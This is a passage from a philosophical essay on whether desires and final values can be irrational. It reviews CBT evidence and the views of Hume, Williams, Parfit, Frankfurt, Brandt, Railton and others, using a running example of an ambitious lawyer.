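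Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2023) combined 409 depression trials, covering 52,702 patients, in *Cognitive behavior therapy vs. control conditions, other psychotherapies, pharmacotherapies and combined treatment*. They found no clear evidence that CBT works better than other psychotherapies. This counts slightly against Beck's theory, since therapists of other schools may spend much less time disputing beliefs.

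A therapy can work for reasons other than those its inventors give. As *Are the parts as good as the whole* explains, one way to find out whether part of a treatment matters is to remove it and see if patients do worse. In *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to three treatments. One group received only behavioural activation, in which patients plan and take up rewarding activities. Another also learned to challenge automatic thoughts. The third received full cognitive therapy, which also dealt with patients' deeper beliefs about themselves.

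The patients who received full therapy did no better than the others, either when treatment ended or six months later. Jacobson and his colleagues later reported that behavioural activation was also as good as full therapy at preventing relapse over two years. They therefore questioned whether therapists must confront patients' core beliefs directly.

With about 50 patients in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. It also did not show that beliefs are irrelevant, because negative thinking declined as much in patients who received only behavioural activation as in the others. A man who is sure that his friends are tired of him may change his mind when he rings one of them and she suggests lunch. In that case his belief was still part of the problem, but he corrected it without introspection.

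More recent evidence suggests that questioning one's thoughts does help. In *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression*, Furukawa and colleagues (2025) taught different skills to 3,936 adults with mild symptoms of depression. After six weeks, learning to question negative thoughts had reduced symptoms by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for behavioural activation. People who learned two skills did not get twice the benefit, which may mean the skills partly work in the same way.

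Researchers have also examined whether changes in belief explain patients' improvement. Lemmens and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of depression treatments, mostly CBT. According to *Mediators of outcome in adolescent psychotherapy*, which summarises their review, about half the studies found that some psychological change, usually in thinking, accounted for part of the benefit. Only 12 met the requirement that the change come before the improvement, and none met all the standard criteria for showing how a treatment works.

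Later studies are also mixed. In *Distorted thoughts as a mediator of depressive symptoms*, patients with more distorted thoughts in week 8 of treatment tended to have worse symptoms in week 12, but an earlier study had found only that thoughts and symptoms changed together. *Testing Mechanisms of Change for Text Message–Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports a randomised trial with depressed young adults. When the researchers tested changes in distorted thinking alone, these seemed to explain 41 per cent of the treatment's benefit. When the researchers also took account of how active people were and how much they dwelt on their problems, distorted thinking no longer had a clear effect of its own, but dwelling on problems did.

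The general rules that Beck's patients live by are closer to values than their passing thoughts are, but the evidence about them is weaker. *Predictors, Moderators, and Mediators Associated With Treatment Outcome in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a trial of group CBT for adolescents in which changes in automatic thoughts helped explain recovery but changes in dysfunctional attitudes did not. In another trial, with 439 adolescents, a decline in perfectionism helped explain recovery, but this was not specific to those who received CBT, so some may have become less perfectionistic without anyone arguing them out of it.

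These studies measured symptoms such as low mood, not what patients valued. They support the claim that people can change some painful feelings by examining their thoughts, which is less than Rand or the Stoics claimed. Psychologists have tested in separate experiments whether people's values can change too. If Anna stops believing that she is worthless without admiration and then loses interest in client dinners, that belief probably explained much of her interest. If she still looks forward to them, she values her standing for some other reason, and her therapist has not shown that anything is wrong with it.

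## Whether a final value can be irrational in itself

Suppose Anna no longer believes that she is worthless without admiration. She has no other false beliefs about her career or her friends, and her preferences are consistent, but she still values her professional standing for its own sake and puts it above her friendships. On David Hume's view, nobody could show that this preference is contrary to reason.

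### Hume's argument

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), uses the word "passions" for desires and aversions as well as for emotions such as grief and hope. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Reasoning discovers what is true or false, either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects.
2. So something can be contrary to reason only if it represents the world as being a certain way and gets it wrong.
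3. A passion represents nothing. Being angry is a condition a man is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall.
4. A passion can therefore be called unreasonable only because of a judgement that goes with it. Either the person believes in something that does not exist, or he chooses means that will not achieve his end.
5. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and the passion is not.

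A man may want a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stop wanting it when someone convinces him that it isn't.

Hume also argues that reasoning never moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts, and if he didn't care about paying them, the total would not move him to act. Hume infers that reasoning cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. This is why he calls reason the slave of the passions.

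Hume notoriously remarks that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. In the next sentence he says the same of a man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so he is not defending selfishness. He thinks neither man has made a mistake in reasoning. He could still call the first one a monster, because he thinks moral judgements come from feeling.

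Most people would say the first man is also out of his mind, and Hume can explain why. Some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. Someone who thinks reason forbids destroying the world may just have a calm attachment to the world.

The third step of the argument is doubtful as Hume states it. A man who is angry with his brother for losing the car keys is angry *about* something, whereas his height is not about anything. But Hume does not need to deny this. A desire can have an object without describing the world. A farmer who wants rain, for example, is not mistaken if it stays dry. To block the argument at this step, a critic would have to show that desires can be false, as Gregory does when he identifies them with beliefs about reasons.

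### Petrol, gin and deliberation

Hume's argument leaves more room for criticizing people's values than his remark about the finger suggests. Bernard Williams shows how much in *Internal and external reasons*. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve motives she already has, or could reach from them by deliberating well. He counts desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives.

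In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams says that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. Derek Parfit, who rejects most of Williams's view, agrees about cases like this. In Parfit's example, someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump.

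Deliberation can do much more than find means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to decide what would make it entertaining. If she has two aims that seem to conflict, she may be able to pursue one after the other, and if she can't, she can ask which matters more to her. Williams also gives a large role to imagination. A couple who dream of moving to the country might picture the house in February, with the nearest shop nine miles away, and find that they no longer want to go. They may have had no false beliefs about the winter, but they had never thought about it in detail.

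Williams accepts that deliberation may leave some people unmoved. If a man says he has no interest in taking the medicine he needs, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But Williams concludes that if the man really doesn't, and sound deliberation wouldn't change this, he has no reason to take the medicine.

Other people may insist that a person has a reason to do something even if nothing he cares about supports doing it. Williams calls this an external reason, and illustrates it with Owen Wingrave, from a Henry James story. Owen's family tell him that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about the military. Williams argues that if the family's tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist because of it. He could do that if he came to believe that family honour was a reason, but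 then he would have acquired a new motive. The family must therefore mean that Owen would acquire this motive if he deliberated correctly. Williams asks what he could deliberate *from*, since by hypothesis nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist.

Someone who believes in external reasons could reply that people sometimes acquire a motive by coming to see something. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, recalls being bored by Mark Rothko's paintings and later coming to like them. This did not feel to Kirwin like a mere change of taste, because the paintings seemed always to have had a depth that Kirwin had been unable to see. If they did have that depth, Kirwin gained a motive by getting something right, without deriving it from earlier motives. But the feeling of having seen something is weak evidence that one has, since Owen might also feel, after enough time among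 soldiers, that he had been blind to military honour all his life.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Hume's two kinds of mistake do not obviously cover someone whose preferences run in a circle. Philosophers usually try to show what is wrong with such preferences by describing a money pump, a series of trades that exploits them. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean has three job contracts to offer you. You prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose you start with contract A and would pay $20 to act on each of these preferences.

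| The dean offers | You accept because | You have paid |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | you prefer C to A | $20 |
| B in exchange for C | you prefer B to C | $40 |
| A in exchange for B | you prefer A to B | $60 |

You now have the contract you started with, and the dean is already reaching for C again.

In practice you might see where the trades were leading and refuse the first one. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses objections of this kind, which point out that people can avoid exploitation without becoming any more rational. Levy argues that these objections also apply to a newer version of the argument designed to escape them. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump for people who do look ahead. It assumes that they will stay rational, and trust themselves to, but only in situations they could reach by rational choices.

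The preferences are defective even if nobody can be made to pay for having them. If the dean put all three contracts on the desk and told you to take one, you would prefer another to whichever you took. The lost $60 is best seen as a symptom of this defect.

A follower of Hume can accept all of this. The argument shows that your three preferences are inconsistent, but not that any one of them is wrong, and you could solve the problem by changing whichever you liked. Hume did not mention this kind of fault, so his followers have to add it to his list, where it fits well enough because you are failing by your own standards. The man who would destroy the world to save his finger may rank every outcome consistently, in which case he does not have this fault and the dean can't pump money out of him.

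### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks Hume was wrong to assume that reasoning is concerned only with truth and falsity. There are reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives a person no reason to act. Parfit argues that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. He imagines someone who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time. This person knows that he will hate the pain and that it won't relieve his guilt or benefit him in any other way.

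Parfit admits that perhaps few actual desires are irrational in the way he describes. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, but he thinks neither attitude can be irrational. He borrows from Thomas Nagel the example of a man who wants there to be parsley on the moon, and calls this an excellent whim. Even someone who chooses the worse of two pains may have a good explanation, such as penance or an attempt to toughen himself.

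Parfit's most famous example is imaginary. A man cares about the quality of all his future experiences except pains and pleasures on future Tuesdays, an attitude Parfit calls Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. His only ground for choosing the agony is that it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks this is no reason. Parfit concludes that "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

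Parfit answers the objection that the case is too bizarre to teach us anything by comparing it with attitudes closer to real ones. Many people care less about a pain the further in the future it is. Parfit imagines a man who instead cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his house, but would not help those a mile and a quarter away. Both men draw an arbitrary line, which Parfit thinks is the clearest way for a pattern of concern to be irrational.

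It is hard to get from these cases to a general rule. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, points out that most of us have firm preferences that conflict with the plausible idea that people should care equally about all parts of their lives. For example, many people would rather learn that they had ten hours of agony yesterday than that they face one hour tomorrow. Anyone who calls this preference irrational needs to show that the distinction between past and future is as arbitrary as the one between Tuesday and other days.

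Parfit also takes for granted that pain matters. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, asks why Parfit needs no argument for giving pain a rational importance that he would not give to the smell of eucalyptus. Like Parfit, Adams does not find it plausible that people always have most reason to do what is best for themselves. But he objects that Parfit demands a special argument from those who do find it plausible, and gives none for his own starting point. Parfit could fairly reply that the importance of pain is more obvious than any argument for it. Hume's followers can say that it is obvious to people because they care about their future pains, and that the man in the example does not care about pains on future Tuesdays.

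### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the man seems mistaken mainly because Parfit describes him so briefly. In her view, once we fill in the details and make his attitudes coherent, he seems strange but no longer clearly mistaken. Richard Chappell describes and criticises her two versions of the man in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

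In the first version, which fits Parfit's own description, the man's concern returns at midnight. He arranges the agony on Monday and is horrified on Tuesday, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. He could also be money-pumped, since on Monday he would pay to swap Wednesday's mild operation for Tuesday's agonizing one, and early on Tuesday he would pay to swap back. This gives a follower of Hume only a little to criticise, because the man's preferences never clash at any one time, and someone who changes her mind about a sofa can lose money in the same way.

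In the second version, the man is also indifferent to his pain on Tuesday itself. Street calls him Indy and supposes that evolution gave him an odd constitution. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is calmly detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. If the pain doesn't trouble him when it comes, it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy is no longer a test of Parfit's claim, because pain is not as bad for him on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Parfit needs a man who would suffer just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day, but who discounts the suffering *because* it falls on a Tuesday.

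To find out whether Indy is such a man, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine can make him suffer intensely on Tuesday, while making him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain, or it can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man seemed to be.

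Chappell is right that Indy is too easy a case. The dilemma does less damage to Street's broader view, because she could accept that Indy would choose Tuesday and still deny that he was making a mistake. She would have to admit that he no longer seems reasonable, but she and Parfit disagree about whether to trust that impression.

It would not help Street to call the man's indifference to Tuesday's agony a matter of taste, like not caring for chocolate. In *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), Chappell distinguishes a taste, which concerns what an experience is like for someone, from a preference, a ranking the person endorses on reflection. Tuesday's agony feels the same to this man as Wednesday's would, so he is treating like cases differently. Street would have to say that the cases are not alike *to him*, because he cares what day it is, and Parfit would reply that he shouldn't care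 about that.

### Frankfurt's defect of the will

Harry Frankfurt agrees with Hume that the man who would destroy the world to save his finger has made no logical mistake. But Frankfurt thinks that people who call this man crazy mean it literally. He calls the man volitionally irrational, meaning that the defect is in the man's will. The man is willing to do something that other people could not bring themselves to do under any circumstances.

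Frankfurt compares this with logic. Just as a person who thinks that a contradiction might be true has gone beyond the limits of formal reason, someone who regards destroying the world as a serious option has gone beyond the limits of what human beings can will. Even if he thought it over carefully and decided to accept the scratch, having to think about it would show that something was wrong with him.

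Frankfurt traces these limits to volitional necessities, some of which he thinks belong to human nature. People cannot be wholly indifferent to staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with others, or escaping chronic suffering and endless boredom. A person can have reason to choose death or isolation for the sake of something else, but if he loved either for its own sake, nobody could make sense of his life. Frankfurt calls such a person's will "deformed" rather than mistaken. One could not correct him with evidence, because he hasn't overlooked anything.

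Frankfurt's account explains why the man seems mad without requiring values that exist independently of human beings. Its weakness is that its standard depends on what people happen to be like. If nearly everyone became indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, the wills of the few who still worried about it would look deformed. Frankfurt accepts that human nature could have been different, but Parfit would say that agony on a Tuesday would still be worth avoiding. It can also be hard to tell whether a limit comes from human nature or from a particular society. At various times, people have found it unthinkable to marry someone of another race or to leave a father unavenged. Frankfurt recognizes that many necessities are personal and can change, so he would need evidence that a particular one is universal before calling those who lack it irrational.

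### What the disagreement is about

Part of the disagreement is about the word "irrational". Parfit says it would hardly matter if Hume's followers refused to apply the word to desires, provided they agreed that some desires give people no good reason to act. But many of them do not agree. If nothing the man cares about could lead him to spare the world, Williams has to say that he has no reason to spare it. Parfit could say that he has an overwhelming reason, because billions of people would die. Both would try to stop him, and they could agree on every fact about his psychology. They disagree about whether some things are worth wanting or avoiding regardless of what anyone cares about. Frankfurt denies that any are, but still calls the man irrational.

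The examples cannot settle this, because each side can explain why the man seems mad. Parfit's best cases are about pain, since someone in agony would find it very hard to believe that her pain is bad only because of an attitude she happens to have. But a person could accept that pain is bad for everyone and still doubt that there is a fact about how much friendship is worth compared with professional standing.

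Hume would have no argument against Anna's preferences if her beliefs were true and her preferences consistent. He could still try to change her feelings, perhaps by describing her friend looking at the empty chair at the birthday dinner. Williams could ask her to think harder about what she wants. "Standing" is as vague as "an entertaining evening", and she may find that she wants the respect of four or five lawyers whose work she admires, which would take fewer client dinners. If she still preferred the dinners after fully imagining both lives, Williams could call her inconsiderate or selfish, but he would not say that she was overlooking a reason. Some philosophers treat a similar exercise of imagination as the test of whether a desire is rational.

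Frankfurt could not call Anna volitionally irrational, because many people can bring themselves to miss a birthday for work. He could only encourage her to find out which of the two she loves more.

Parfit could tell Anna that she is wrong about what is worth wanting, but his examples give him little support. Some involve people who care about something only on certain days or within a certain distance, and Anna's concern for her friends has no such limits. He also thinks that wanting to achieve something, as an artist or a scientist does, is no less rational than wanting what is best for oneself, though he suspects that it may be irrational to want to stay down a cave longer than anyone else. He could therefore ask Anna whether she wants to be an excellent lawyer or just to be ranked above the others. If she just wants the ranking, he might say that her desire is a little like wanting to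 stay down the cave longest.

Kirwin believes that values are there to be discovered, but would not expect everyone to have the same priorities. In Kirwin's example, several people walk into a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist notices a rare orchid, and a detective notices that someone has cleaned the room too well. All of them see what is really there. In the same way, people with different histories may be good at appreciating different values. A friend who thought that Anna was missing something could invite her on a walking holiday in the hope that she would begin to see it. Anna might reply that her friend has never understood the value of a well-run law firm, and invite her to the office for the same reason.

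## Informed reflection as the test of a value

People often stop wanting something once they know more about it. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable. People may also not want something they would enjoy, such as pineapple, because they have never tried it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) uses these examples to explain why philosophers who think a person's good depends on her desires usually mean the desires she would have if she were better informed. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick similarly suggested that the desirable is what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

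Some philosophers use informed reflection to test whether a desire is rational. This test falls between Hume's view, which allows very little criticism of a desire that rests on no false belief, and Parfit's, which requires facts about what is worth wanting. Anna, for instance, knows that people who neglect their friends tend to lose them, but she may never have thought about it for more than a moment.

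### Brandt's procedure

The American philosopher Richard Brandt worked out a detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire irrational if it would not survive the kind of reflection he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, and Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

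1. The person picks out something she wants for its own sake. She can check this by asking whether she would still want it if she put its probable consequences out of her mind.
2. She gathers the relevant facts, drawing on the science of her day, publicly available evidence and logic. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect this particular desire.
3. She represents these facts to herself as vividly as possible.
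4. She does this repeatedly and at suitable times. A man who overeats, for instance, would think about his heart on the way to the fridge as well as at the doctor's.
5. If the desire would disappear, it is irrational. If it would survive, or if the process would create it, it is rational.

A desire can be irrational even if nobody carries out the procedure, because its irrationality depends on what would happen if someone did. Brandt also allows only facts and logic to influence the person. A clinical therapist might encourage a patient or teach him to relax, but Brandt rules out induced moods, rewards, evaluative language and the prestige of the person supplying the information, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. Anna's friend could therefore tell her how many birthdays she has missed, but not that her ambition is shallow.

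Brandt expects facts to change even basic desires because he thinks people acquire many desires by association. Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, on Brandt's theory, an association between two things weakens if a person stops experiencing them together, pairs one of them with something unpleasant, or reminds herself of the differences between things she has been lumping together. The last matters most for Brandt because people can do it by thinking.

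He identifies four common sources of faulty desires, and Piper gives examples of them. One is false belief, as when someone wants to be a stockbroker to please her parents, who would prefer her to be happy. Another is borrowed attitudes, which can put a man off a low-status job he would have enjoyed. A third is generalizing from untypical cases, as when someone bitten by one dog avoids all dogs. Finally, early deprivation can leave a person with an exaggerated desire for whatever was missing, such as money after a poor childhood or recognition after a neglected one.

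Anna no longer believes that she is worthless without admiration, but her ambition could still have the other faults. She may have adopted her father's contempt for obscure lawyers before she had met any. Perhaps she saw a head teacher turn polite on learning who her father was, when she was twelve, and concluded that people are kind only to those who matter. Perhaps her father rarely noticed her except when she won a prize. In Brandt's procedure, she would recall all this whenever a client invitation arrived. She would also picture the colleague who is unknown outside the firm but liked by everyone in it. Her desire for standing would be irrational in Brandt's sense if after some months she no longer minded where the firm came in the rankings, and rational if she minded as much as ever.

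Piper doubts that desires like this one would fade. Someone who thinks back to a poor childhood may become prouder of being rich and want to be richer still, and Anna might feel the same about the girl who had to win prizes.

### Asking a better-informed self for advice

What an informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what an uninformed person should want. For example, a traveller who knew everything would not want to look up the time of her train, but an ordinary traveller should. Peter Railton's theory of a person's good avoids this problem. In a passage from *Moral Realism* (1986) quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines a person, A, who acquires complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and becomes A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were back in A's position.

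Michael Smith uses an example from Gary Watson that shows why the difference matters. A man has just lost a game of squash so badly that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But in his actual state he would probably hit his opponent if he walked over, so his rational self would want him to leave the court. Likewise, an Anna who knew everything might have no interest in law firm rankings but still want the actual Anna, who would be bored without her ambition, to keep some of it.

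In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis gives an account of value in general. He defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something, in his view, is to desire to desire it, so an addict who hates his craving does not value the drug. Conditions are ideal when people have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining thoroughly what it would be like to have it. They need not know every other fact about it.

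Lewis and Brandt could disagree about Anna if she imagined both lives as fully as anyone can and still craved eminence, but wished she didn't. The craving would pass Brandt's test because it survived this reflection, while Lewis would say that she was not disposed to value eminence.

Lewis also has to say who "we" are, since two people might imagine the same things and end up valuing different ones. Smith thinks that fully rational people would agree. Smith (1989) was concerned with what makes acts right, and in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he applied a similar idea to reasons for action generally, arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want her to do it in her circumstances. To be fully rational, people must have true beliefs and try to make their desires more unified and coherent.

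Smith's evidence is that people argue about what there is reason to do as if there were an answer, and sometimes come to agree. This gives some support to the idea that argument can bring people closer to agreement, but much less to the idea that they would fully agree. A miser could become more coherent by becoming more thoroughly miserly, and a philanthropist by becoming more generous. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. His version is the most ambitious, since it could show that Anna's ranking was wrong for anyone in her position, but it also depends on the most doubtful assumption.

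### Whether anyone could take in all the facts

Velleman objects that the same fact can be represented in many ways, which can have different effects on what a person wants. Suppose Anna will probably see a friend about sixty more times. She could think of this as a number, as a series of dinners over twenty years, or as the last time they say goodbye. All three could be accurate and vivid, but the third is more likely to make her want to go to her friend's birthday party.

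Experiments on how people make choices support him. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was the choice of 18 per cent of those who read how many patients survive each treatment and 44 per cent of those who read how many die, although the two sets of figures were equivalent.

Brandt could ask the person to go through every representation, but the result might depend on which came last, and their number has no obvious limit. A more modest reply is that a desire fails the test only if it would disappear however the person pictured the facts. This would leave many desires, possibly including Anna's, neither clearly rational nor clearly irrational.

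Railton's version has a further problem, because the informed self must compare whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". Some experiences, like those that interest Paul, cannot be fully understood from a description, so the informed self would have to live through them. But the earlier lives would affect how he experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an informed self who has already lived through dozens of first kisses can no longer find out what the next would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

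The informed self might instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he might judge a monastic life wonderful while living it and stifling when he later remembers it alongside the others. It isn't clear which judgement should count.

*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post in which Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument, points out that these difficulties are fatal only if the informed self must never make a mistake. Gwern also describes a reply from Stephen Campbell, who suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, much as people do with flavours of ice cream. This is enough for a rough guide to how to live, but less satisfactory for Railton, who wants to say what a person's good *is* and would have to accept that it is sometimes indefinite.

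Rosati (1995) argues that a being who could compare very different lives might have no point of view of its own. Someone might, for example, be choosing between a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of cheerful obtuseness. She could fully appreciate the first only if she were sensitive, and the second only if she didn't notice what a sensitive person notices. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely in going from one to the other that it is hard to see whose preference would decide between them.

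Rosati doubts that a person would have to care what such an adviser wanted for her, even if one could exist. Suppose a man tells his friends all their faults. His adviser, who understands how much this hurts them, might want him to stop. But the adviser needed empathy to understand this, and a man without empathy may not care what his empathetic self wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, compares him to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order a pie.

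One way to keep the adviser recognizable is to give it less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept a version in which people know everything they are capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Beaulieu's reply to Rosati, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, is that people's present motives include their ideals of what kind of person to be. The tactless man may be unmoved by his friends' feelings and still want to be someone friends can rely on. If so, the adviser is appealing to something he already cares about.

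Loeb (1995) thinks difficulties of this kind are fundamental. He finds two intuitions behind full-information theories and argues that no single theory can accommodate both. People want their good to be connected with what motivates them, and they also want it to reflect a proper understanding of the options. A limited amount of information often satisfies both. But the more an adviser has to change to understand everything, the less its wishes resemble the person's own.

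### Compulsions that survive and pleasures that don't

A destructive desire could pass Brandt's test. Sennett discusses an alcoholic who has lost his job, his family and his friends, knows exactly why, and goes on drinking. If no amount of vivid reflection would weaken his desire to drink, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this kind of result, writing that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these count as rational.

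Brandt defines a rational desire as any desire that is not irrational, so every desire is one or the other. Sennett suggests adding a third group. Desires that reflection would weaken would be irrational, those it would create or strengthen would be rational, and those it would not affect would be neither. The alcoholic's craving would then fall in the third group, which sounds better than calling it rational but still does not explain what is wrong with it.

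Brandt also cannot say that the alcoholic is ignoring relevant information. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book, Piper objects that Brandt counts information as relevant only if it would affect the desire. If articles about liver damage don't change a drinker's desire for alcohol, then by this definition liver damage has no bearing on whether that desire is rational.

Some desires that seem harmless also fail the test. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner, but losing the desire if he thought repeatedly and vividly about where tripe comes from. He also imagines a man who wants to spend his life with someone, but would stop wanting to if he knew every thought she had ever had. The man will never know them, so it is hard to see why this should give him a reason to leave her. Squeamishness or insecurity would explain why these desires disappeared, and neither shows that anything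 was wrong with them.

Hubin concludes that it matters whether a desire *should* survive reflection, not whether it *would*. This is a powerful objection because Brandt cannot simply replace "would" with "should" in his test. Saying that a desire for tripe should survive thoughts of a cow's stomach requires a judgement about which facts count against eating tripe, and Brandt designed his test to avoid such judgements.

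Brandt might appeal to the practical advantages of having desires that pass his test. He argues that most people prefer to have rational desires and that irrational ones tend to harm the people who have them. But Brandt admits, as Hubin notes, that this argument has no force for someone who does not care about happiness or about avoiding internal conflict. It also gives the tripe-eater little reason to worry, because his dinner does him no harm.

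In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper makes the related criticism that Brandt's account of how the desires disappear confuses conditioning with reasoning. Suppose a man cannot relax because his parents punished him for playing when he was a child. If he keeps reminding himself that nobody will punish him now, his aversion may gradually fade. He will be better off, but Piper thinks that Brandt has then identified which desires are psychologically healthy, not which are rational.

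In this example the man does correct something like a mistake, since he had been reacting as if play still led to punishment. Piper's criticism is stronger when there is no mistake to correct. Brandt worried that almost any learned attachment, including a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother, might weaken if people kept reminding themselves how they acquired it. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would actually diminish it, not merely because it conceivably could. Piper replies that the two don't differ, since both are claims about an imaginary situation. But they do differ, since a dropped glass could conceivably bounce but would actually break. Still, nobody has put people's love of their mothers through Brandt's procedure, and if that love did fade after a thousand repetitions, most people would conclude that the procedure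 is a poor test of irrationality.

Piper describes another reading of the test, in which a desire survives reflection because the person recognizes that it is rational. This would explain why the alcoholic's craving should not pass just because it persists. But on this reading, reflection is a way to find out which desires are rational, so the test needs a separate account of what makes a desire rational.

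### Why an informed desire should count for more

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who bases value on desire should prefer informed desires to actual ones. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery could not make the watch more accurate. Similarly, correcting people's desires makes sense if there are independent facts about what is good for them. But if wanting something is what makes it good, Enoch thinks it is unclear why desires should be corrected.

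A philosopher could say that informed desires simply give more plausible answers. Enoch considers this ad hoc, because it looks as if the philosopher already knows which answers are right and is adjusting the theory to fit.

Sobel attacked full-information accounts in 1994, but he defends them here. Someone testing carefully which ice cream she likes best would rinse her palate between flavours and avoid tasting just after brushing her teeth. This lets her taste what the ice cream is really like, without assuming that there is a flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel argues that information similarly gives people an accurate idea of their options. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines and, in a sense, does not want the actual one.

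Sobel also denies that informed desires must be alien to the person. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and they do not feel that a good restaurant has been forced on them just because they had never heard of it.

This is a convincing reason to correct a wrong or incomplete picture, but it gives less support to the more demanding parts of Brandt's procedure. The man who wants tripe may already know what it tastes like and where it comes from, in which case repeating these facts to him at mealtimes would not make his picture of it more accurate.

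Enoch allows that his objection does not apply to philosophers who want to revise the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel points out that this exempts several of the best-known theories, including Brandt's, which Brandt offered as a replacement for ordinary talk about what is good. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Another option is to return to actual desires but count only basic ones. The woman's basic desire may be for a happy life with someone, and marrying her sweetheart is a bad way to get it. Hubin prefers this approach, and Murphy (1999), in "The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory", also abandons hypothetical desires. Both avoid imagining an all-knowing adviser, but they find it harder to explain why pineapple would be good for someone who has never wanted to try it. They could say that she wants to eat things she enjoys, though a person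 can come to love something without having wanted anything of the kind.

### Reflecting with limited information

Much of this criticism targets informed reflection as a *definition* of what is rational or good. People can still use it to look for things they have overlooked. Anna could compare an evening at a client dinner with one in a friend's kitchen, rather than her whole life as an eminent lawyer with her whole life as a devoted friend. She could also ask people who have had more of each kind of evening. A retired partner could tell her how long the satisfaction of a promotion lasted. If he seems bitter, she should talk to another one, since Brandt is right that people generalize from untypical cases.

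She should also picture the same evening in more than one way. If she is drawn to the friend's kitchen only when she imagines candles and laughter, she could picture it again with the washing-up and the long drive home. A preference that holds under both descriptions is less likely to depend on which description she happened to choose.

If her desire for standing does begin to fade, she can ask what weakened it. She may have discovered that the clients barely remember who came to dinner, which she would mention to a younger colleague with the same ambitions. Or she may have thought about the dinners so often that she is sick of them, as she could become sick of her favourite song. She would expect her colleague to take only the discovery seriously as a reason for her to decline the next invitation.

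## What the origin of a value can show

Anna suspects that she got her ambition from her father. Some philosophers think that learning where an attitude came from can give a person a reason to doubt it, even if it would survive Brandt's test.

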